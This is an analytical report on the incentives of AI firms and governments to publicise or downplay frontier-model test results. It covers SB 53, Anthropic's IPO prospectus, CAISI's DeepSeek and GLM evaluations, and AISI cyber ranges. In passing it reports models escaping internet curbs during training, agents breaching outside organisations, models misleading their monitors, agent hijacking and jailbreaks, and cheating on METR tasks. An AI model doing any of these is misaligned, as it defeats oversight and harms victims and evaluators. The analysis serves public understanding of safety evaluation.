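Companies also need to keep researchers, many of whom worry about safety. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reported that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of development. In September, an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned and called for a pause. Publishing bad results may help a company keep such people, and concealing those results would be risky with so many potential whistleblowers. But nobody has measured how much these pressures affect what companies publish.

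### Disclosure law and Anthropic's prospectus

The law requires some disclosures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. It also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. The ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a misleading claim that a model might blackmail someone would probably fall outside the ban.

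A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus describing the main risks to investors. Anthropic published one on 26 October 2026. Risk factors filled 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An earlier draft that leaked to the press had 80 such pages out of 261, so their share fell slightly, from 31% to 28%. The page count is a poor measure of alarm because the risks include the loss of key staff, dependence on a few customers and opposition to data centres, as well as "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

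*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, from CBS News, cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, as saying that long lists of risks are common in IPO filings. The law encourages them. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the filing misstated an important fact, or left out one that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled by the rest. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 also bans misleading investors in other public statements, which could include a blog post about a test, but investors who sue under that rule must prove intent or recklessness.

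In practice, a company faces more legal risk from leaving out a danger than from including an unlikely one. Shareholders can sue if it omits a danger that later causes losses, but people frightened away by an overstated danger have bought no shares and so have no claim under Section 11. However, a company that inflated its model's hacking results might mislead investors about how good its product is, and anyone who paid too much for the shares could have a case. Some US appeals courts have also held that describing something as a mere possibility can mislead investors if it has already happened, which gives companies a reason to mention real incidents. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, cites a 2025 hacking campaign that used the company's Claude Code tool, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

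*The State of AI*, an industry news site, argued before the filing that Anthropic risked unusually little by talking about existential risk until its officers and directors had to sign a document about it. But signing a broad warning carries little risk when the warning also protects the signers from lawsuits, so the sentence about existential risk is weak evidence of what they believe. Anthropic's admission that it might fail to identify which capabilities it should restrict is more informative because it concerns the company's own tests, though it also protects against lawsuits.

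In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the prospectus plays down the danger. He notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats misaligned models mostly as an ordinary technical problem, which makes Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, Anthropic spoke more mildly to investors than to the public. One would expect the opposite if its warnings were aimed at investors. But lawyers write prospectuses in a flat style whatever the subject, so the difference in tone may mean little. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) treats the filing as a precedent for later listings. If other AI companies copy the wording, readers will learn even less from it about any one company.

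### What publicity costs

Delays are the most visible loss. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal system used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company has also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders can't easily estimate how much money such delays cost. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter, but its six-week delay affects a model that doesn't exist yet, and nobody knows what customers would have paid for it.

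Most of this loss came from the danger itself, not from announcing it. OpenAI would have lost those days of training even if it had told nobody. Publicity may even recover some of the loss. When the AP asked what the companies stood to gain from their warnings, for example, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois pointed to the pause. A warning is therefore a costly signal only to the extent that the company lost something by issuing it.

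It is hard to separate what a company loses by publishing an alarming result from what it loses because its models are dangerous. On 30 September an official of the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the disclosure does not appear to have prompted it. Anthropic has also told investors that it may be unable to buy enough insurance against lawsuits over harm from its models. That problem comes mainly from the danger of the models, although a published warning could help a plaintiff show that the company knew about a risk.

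### The incentive to say little

A company can avoid bad publicity by publishing less, and Goldman worried that the reaction to Anthropic's blackmail test would lead other developers to do so. Even before that reaction, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, and Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in March. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that a serious incident at any company could damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company has a reason to hope that its competitors keep quiet.

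Incidents with outside victims are harder to hide. In the table, the Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the Anthropic dates from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and the dates for OpenAI's training run from Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The AP reported the incidents that took place on government websites.

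| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When it became public | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agents break into or probe US and Australian government websites | Summer, for the US sites | September | Transluce; OpenAI also disclosed the US cases |
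| OpenAI system reaches the internet during training | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI |

These intervals, of which Anthropic's three months or more looks the worst, are measured from the event rather than from its discovery. OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until 20 July, four days after the victim had made it public. Judging a company's candour requires knowing when it discovered the event, and that date is often missing. SB 53 requires developers to report certain critical incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, but does not require them to tell the public.

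The table also leaves out anything nobody disclosed. Hugging Face could report a break-in because it was the victim. When a model does something alarming in a simulated environment, there may be no witness outside the company, so unflattering test results are much easier to suppress than incidents.

### Sincere warnings

Some of the people who issue these warnings clearly mean them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems. That is an unlikely way to advertise a company about to sell shares. The concern also predates the 2026 listing. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described Hubinger's attempts to build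 a deliberately deceptive model and see whether standard training would remove the deception. The founders were already saying then that they had left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first, though they could have been building a brand from the start.

Axios's report of 24 November 2026, which cited more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, is further evidence of what staff believe. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, the sources described tests in which unreleased models hid how they had reached an answer, or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported that some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Several employees feared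 that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

Because the sources are unnamed, readers cannot tell how senior they are, what they saw first-hand or how many colleagues agree with them. Two dozen people are a small fraction of the workforce (Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees), and the most worried are probably the most likely to talk to a journalist. But any who hold shares in their company had a financial reason to stay silent. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. The report is decent evidence that some insiders are frightened, but much weaker evidence about any particular model, because it included no test data that outsiders could examine.

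### Why timing does not settle the question

There is direct evidence for some of these motives. Amodei has said that safety attracts customers, both companies campaign for particular rules, and the law compels some disclosures. There is also good evidence that at least some staff are sincere. The claims about share prices, small rivals and present harms are weaker. The companies might well benefit in those ways, but the critics quoted here cite no document or witness showing that such a benefit changed a test or an announcement.

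A more capable model both produces more alarming results and makes its developer worth more, so warnings and share sales would tend to coincide even if the company were candid. Critics can point out that the warnings grew louder just before a record share sale, but this is weaker evidence of cynicism than it may seem. If a candid company and a cynical one were equally likely to issue loud warnings in the summer of 2026, the timing is no evidence either way. Companies also don't always choose the timing. Fortune reported on Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it, and Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

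Cases in which a candid company and a cynical one would behave differently are more useful. A company that only wanted to warn people about Mythos Preview could have let the AI Security Institute publish its findings first, without a launch page or a list of famous partners. Anthropic's decision not to do so somewhat supports the marketing explanation. Its postponement of the next model somewhat weakens that explanation, because the news came after the company had raised $93.5 billion from the share sale. But insiders still had reason to care about the share price, because up to 303 million more shares were due to become available for sale on 15 December.

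## Why governments publicise test results or play them down

Much of the independent evidence about frontier models comes from two government agencies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their governments have interests too, so readers should check official statements against the evidence as carefully as they check companies' statements.

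### The two agencies

According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute exists to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier AI is. It checks companies' claims, but it does not certify models as safe because it considers the science too immature. It also sees itself as a "constructive partner" to developers.

CAISI is part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that censorship and regulation in the guise of national security would no longer limit innovators (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). President Trump's AI Action Plan then told CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish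 the results.

Taxpayers fund both agencies, and neither has direct regulatory powers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has more influence within its government. It also notes that recent system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found.

Both agencies need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. Google, Microsoft and xAI made testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Leading Chinese developers often release open-weight models, which CAISI can download without their consent. CAISI can therefore criticise DeepSeek without losing access to its models, but a harsh report on an American company might lose it access to that company's unreleased ones. Its public reports would probably concentrate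 on Chinese models even if nobody involved had a political aim.

US security agencies gained more control over the publication of test results in 2026. An executive order of 2 June set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models, and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources as saying that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. CAISI still published reports on two Chinese models in July, so any pause either ended quickly or did not cover them.

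CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job after four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reports that the White House did not list CAISI as a participant in Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for software flaws and access to certain advanced models.

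### Reasons to publish and reasons to keep quiet

Public statements show that some officials want test results to help American firms, which gives them a reason to publicise the results. NIST describes CAISI as a key element in its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. When Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing, he praised open research and wrote that CAISI's reports help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms (Budd, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese AI models to equipment from Huawei, which spread through American telephone networks because it was cheap and worked well, and recommends building an American alternative. None of these statements shows that anyone has altered a result to help American firms.

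Diplomatic influence is a plausible British motive for publicising test results. Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities* says that AISI's report on two years of testing positions the UK as a leading centre for independent assessment. But the government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, emphasised progress more than risk. It said that safeguards were improving and that "huge strides are being made", while acknowledging that testers could still get past every system's safeguards.

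The case for a budget motive is weaker. An agency that finds dangers may get money more easily, but no document cited here connects a particular result to a funding request.

Export controls are a harder case because almost any result can support them, so a finding that suits the policy is little evidence that the policy shaped it. If Chinese models are far behind American ones, officials can say that restrictions on chip sales are working, and if they are close, that the restrictions need tightening. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the gap "narrow and fragile", and reports that China has been catching up despite the restrictions.

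Governments also have reasons to say little. AI has driven much of America's recent economic growth, and alarming results could lead to calls for rules that might slow it. Publishing detailed cyber results could help attackers or reveal what an intelligence agency knows. An agency that depends on companies for voluntary access may also soften its criticism of them, though the vulnerabilities AISI reported suggest that it can still tell them unwelcome things. But the Cato Institute (2026) objected in August that if the government approves models in secret, the public cannot know whether they have serious faults, and may suspect favouritism.

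### Threat inflation

Political scientists use the term threat inflation for efforts by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. The best-known example is the case for invading Iraq in 2003. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, argues that the Bush administration's claims were greatly exaggerated and in some respects baseless, and that the administration withheld or manipulated existing information that undermined many of them. Cavanaugh (2007), in *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD*, adds the first estimates of the Soviet threat and the escalation of the Vietnam War as earlier cases.

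One explanation comes from interest-group economics. A Cato Institute chapter on American foreign policy argues that an expansive policy benefits a few groups, which promote themselves by exaggerating threats, while its costs are spread so widely that few people organise against it. The same could happen with AI if a warning brought contracts to a few firms and slightly higher prices to everyone else.

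This literature suggests that officials inflate a danger when they claim more than their own evidence supports at the time, whether or not they turn out to be right. Similarly, they play a danger down when they claim less than their evidence shows. But outsiders can only judge this when they know what evidence the officials had seen.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.

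The security results were more striking. In a simulated environment, CAISI tested AI agents against agent hijacking, an attack that uses malicious instructions to divert an agent from the user's task. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

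Lutnick concluded that American AI "dominates", that DeepSeek trails "far behind", and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The numbers support only part of this. In December CAISI published a table comparing these models with Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the hacking puzzles in Cybench, and V3.1 solved 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the best American model led by 90.2% to 89.0%. V3.1 also scored higher than gpt-oss, the American model that anyone can download, on six of the table's eight benchmarks. Lutnick's claim about foreign AI went furthest beyond the evidence, since CAISI had tested three models from one company. By the test for threat inflation, the exaggeration was in Lutnick's statements and not in CAISI's figures.

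Ratios can also make a small problem sound large. CAISI found that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the underlying rates as 5% and 12% for DeepSeek and 2% to 3% for the American models. Results also depend heavily on the language of the question. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English.

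The developer Eric Hartford was much harsher, calling the evaluation a political "hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He points out that there is no evidence of backdoors or spyware, but the published findings do not allege any. They concern how easily other people can manipulate the models, which his point does not rebut.

A better objection is that CAISI's security tests do not always compare models under the same conditions. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran a downloaded copy of the Chinese model on its own servers, while it tested American models with their developers' additional safeguards switched on. This is a fair comparison for a business that would run GLM-5.2 itself, but it may be unfair to Z.ai's own online service, which CAISI acknowledges could produce different results.

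CAISI's most quoted figure comes from its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI (2026) estimated each model's ability with a simple form of the psychometric formula given earlier, in which success rises equally sharply with ability on every task. It fitted the abilities and task difficulties to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

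The choice of benchmarks strongly affects this result. DeepSeek V4 was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model in the comparison, on six of the nine benchmarks that CAISI reported for it. The other three show much larger gaps:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | Can outsiders get the tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 32% (estimated from a subset) | Yes |
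| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | 78% | 44% | No |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% | No |

Keeping the last two private makes sense, because a developer cannot train a model on tasks it has never seen. CAISI also says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which would rule out picking the ones that made DeepSeek look bad, but outsiders cannot verify this claim.

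The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The article says CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, whereas an independent index from Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. The two use different tests, so the disagreement does not show that CAISI distorted anything.

Several of CAISI's later findings were awkward for anyone who wanted to show American dominance. DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the overall ability of an American model from six months earlier and the cyber ability of one from four months earlier. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. CAISI also used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, without which GLM-5.2 would have scored 5–10% lower. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports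 that AISI likewise found open-weight models were closing the gap in cyber ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with those models.

CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 also contain no results on Communist Party propaganda. Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, criticises the omission and cites press reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments. A centre that existed only to discredit Chinese AI would be unlikely to drop its most politically damaging test. The motive to favour American firms is well documented, but its effects are clearer in Lutnick's statement than in CAISI's measurements.

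Politicians sometimes claim more than any test could show. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. This is possible, but a good test result could never refute it. The committee's evidence may be in its classified annex, which outsiders cannot read.

### The warnings to banks about Mythos Preview

Within days of Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of the largest American banks about the model. The Bank of England's Governor thought it could "crack the whole cyber risk world open". *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites Reuters for both reactions.

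The public evidence at that point came mostly from Anthropic, and outsiders could check only a few of the flaws. Officials may have known more, because government bodies had tested the model before its release. JPMorganChase, one of Anthropic's launch partners, also had access to the model. But neither the officials nor Anthropic has published a record of what Powell or the Governor had seen, so outsiders cannot tell whether the warnings went beyond the evidence behind them.

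The Governor was describing a possibility, though in dramatic words. A financial supervisor can reasonably warn about an unlikely danger if precautions are cheap. If the precautions cost C and would prevent a loss L should the danger be real, the warning is worth giving whenever the probability of the danger is greater than C/L. For example, if banks spend $10 million on extra checks that would prevent a $1 billion loss, any chance above 1% is enough. Such a warning is good evidence that officials took the risk seriously, but not that they thought disaster was likely.

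Later government testing supported the claim that Mythos Preview was ahead of other models. In July CAISI reported its score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write working attacks for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview achieved 57.2% of the possible attack goals, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38.1%. However, a test on browser flaws is weak evidence about the safety of the banking system.

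Supervisors have a motive to warn too often, since the public blames them more for a crisis they missed than for a false alarm. Nothing suggests that they wanted to help Anthropic. The administration removed Burns later the same month, and Khanna wrote in his letter that many people believe the reason was hostility towards Burns's former employer.

### AISI's own security incident

In July 2026 AISI published an account of a security incident in its own testing. Publishing it was against AISI's immediate interest, because companies may hesitate to give unreleased models to an agency that has trouble containing them. The publicity could also help ministers who want to cut its budget.

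An admission like this is more credible than a warning about someone else, such as a report on a rival country's models, because AISI had more to lose by publishing it. But it does not prove that AISI is disinterested. The institute may have expected the news to leak, or wanted a reputation for candour. The incident also supports AISI's general message that advanced models are hard to control.

### President Trump's "hoax"

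Trump has dismissed talk of AI risks to humanity as a "hoax", and he has a clear reason to play the danger down. The Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times that he has made deals with technology companies that tie the economy more closely to their success.

The Trump administration's actions suggest that it takes at least some of the danger seriously. Trump's Treasury secretary warned the banks about Mythos Preview, and Trump signed an executive order that created a classified process to measure the cyber abilities of advanced models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the administration's impulses on regulation as contradictory.

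If Trump meant that AI poses no serious cyber risk, he contradicted his own officials. If he meant only that AI will not destroy humanity, their hacking tests can neither confirm nor refute that. Calling the concern a hoax designed to help China implies that the people who raise it are dishonest, and the cited reports give no evidence of this. By the standard applied to Lutnick, Trump also went beyond the evidence, though his claim was reassuring.

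### Official results that outsiders can rerun

An outsider needs both the model and the test to reproduce an official result. Many of CAISI's results on Chinese models meet this condition. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and run it on ExploitBench, which is public. AISI has also publicly released Inspect, the software CAISI used to run the test. The score for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark is much harder to check, because Anthropic controls access to the model and CAISI tested a version without some of its safeguards. Outsiders can't reproduce the hijacking results for GLM-5.2 either, because CAISI keeps that test private.

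Even a result that outsiders can rerun may change slightly. CAISI's own report scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported 24%. A gap of two or three points between models may therefore mean little. GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview were more than 30 points apart, which is far too much to explain this way.

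## What simulated tests measure and what they leave out

Repeating a test can show that its result was not due to chance, but not that the result would hold outside the test. Many of the most alarming results come from simulated environments, where testers can watch a model attack a simulated company without harming a real one. The testers choose what to include in the simulation, and their choices affect both the score and what it means.

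### An attack on a simulated company

Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that such puzzles are too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, and poorly represent defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which simulate whole networks.

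Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance (finding out what is on the network). Experts planted the weaknesses and arranged them in a chain. The AI Security Institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

The testers give the model a foothold in the network and tell it to attack. It then works alone, running commands and reading the output. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that each run had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, including both what the model read and what it wrote. The testers told the model whether it had completed the task but gave it no signals of partial progress.

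In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the older Opus 4.6. The three full runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven attempts averaged only about 18, slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three of ten. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a range that includes industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. The April version had never finished that range, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failures were little evidence of how well it could handle the industrial ones.

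The April and May versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, which makes comparisons confusing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics consider GPT-5.5 equal to Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 matched the April version but finished half as many attempts as the May version. Many of AISI's shorter tasks could not have shown a difference between the models, because both solved nearly all of the longest of those tasks.

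### What ten runs can establish

A model that succeeds three times in ten does not necessarily have a 30% success rate. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For three successes in ten, the lower limit is the rate p at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

P(X ≥ 3) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 7%.

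The upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

P(X ≤ 3) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 65%.

Here X is the number of successes in ten independent runs. The same calculation gives these intervals for The Last Ones:

| Model | Attempts finished | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
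| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals overlap a great deal. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a difference at least as large as three completions versus six would occur about 37% of the time. The newer version may well be better, especially given its success on Cooling Tower, but the results on The Last Ones are not enough to show this. Opus 4.6, which never finished, could have a success rate of up to 31%.

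One success shows that a model can complete the attack under these conditions, as long as the testers confirm that it carried out the steps and did not exploit a fault in the test. Estimating how often it succeeds takes many more runs. Even with 30 successes in 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 21% to 40%.

How much the exact rate matters depends on whether an attacker can try again. At a 7% success rate, ten independent attempts give about an even chance of at least one success, so a model at the bottom of the interval is still dangerous if nobody notices the failures. The difference between 7% and 65% matters much more if the first failure alerts a security team that shuts the attacker out.

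All ten attempts were on the same network, so the interval covers only the variation between attempts on that network. A thousand runs would give a precise success rate for The Last Ones but almost no information about how much the rate would vary between companies.

### Adding defences

The Last Ones left out much of what makes real attacks difficult. It had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. The AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. In July 2026, AISI said that its ranges still lacked these defences, although in February 2025 Ghanem had talked about including defensive tools.

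A harder range followed in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had separate sections for corporate, management and research systems. It encrypted or signed internal traffic and ran endpoint protection, which is software that watches individual computers for signs of attack. The model had to recover the hash of the chief administrator's password in the research section. AISI gave it only this objective, with no login details.

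Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended one more early. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's results give an exact confidence interval of 74% to 100% for its success rate, at least on this network. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gave the time as just over five hours, which presumably describes one unusually fast run.

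Nobody had planted a route of weaknesses for the models to find. AISI saw them form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges. This is better evidence of independent problem-solving than The Last Ones could provide.

But Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pass off their connections as coming from inside the network and skip breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off some Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they did not work well inside the simulation. The software lacked the latest security updates. The test added endpoint protection, which ran automatically, but there was still no security team, human or AI, to respond to its alerts.

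AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable as a statement about the models' abilities, since more computing power, better software or a human assistant could have improved their performance. But the findings do not establish a minimum success rate against real companies, because the router fault and the missing protections made the attack easier. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the range's design, thought, however, that the range might be more secure than many real networks. He also warned that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

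AISI's results cannot show that the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, as the same article claims. The results include no run of Mythos Preview on Zero Energy, and AISI said it would test other companies' models later. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the same range, but Mythos Preview and the Astra models were tested on different networks.

### How scoring and harness change the result

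Testers can correctly obtain very different figures from the same model, partly because they use different scoring rules. Suppose a model has the same independent chance s of completing each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, so its chance of finishing is s³². A 30% chance of finishing requires s to be about 96.3%, and a 60% chance requires about 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would double the number of completed attacks. Real steps vary in difficulty and models can retry them, but the example shows why readers should look at the average number of steps completed as well as the number of full takeovers.

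Results also depend on the computing budget. For its shorter cyber tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, but the results understate what the models can do. GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve one of the six longest tasks under this limit, but solved it on every attempt without it. On The Last Ones, three of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving when they reached 100 million tokens. The effect varies widely between tests: raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while nearly doubling it on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro added only 0.3 percentage points.

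Feedback can make a large difference too. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The extra attempts raised scores by 25 points when the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they did not. Such feedback would be unrealistic for someone using a model on an unsolved question. It is less of a problem in The Last Ones, because real attackers can usually tell whether they have taken over a network.

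Cheating creates a harder scoring problem. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, and at over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. An intermediate treatment gave 71 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

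The estimates differ so much partly because of how a time horizon works. It applies the psychometric formula given earlier to the logarithm of task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log₂h − log₂t)))

where t is the task's length, h is the time horizon, and a sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a is 0.6 and the longest tasks in the test take 16 hours. A model that completes 40% of them has a horizon of about 10 hours. At 70% the horizon is about 43 hours, and at 90% it is about 200. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, small changes in scoring produce enormous changes in the estimate, because the formula is extrapolating to tasks that nobody has given the model.

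Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the test is meant to show whether the model can do the work, though it may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success instead measures how good the model is at getting a test to accept its answer. That ability may worry a supervisor more than a long time horizon would, but nobody should report it as 270 hours of skilled work.

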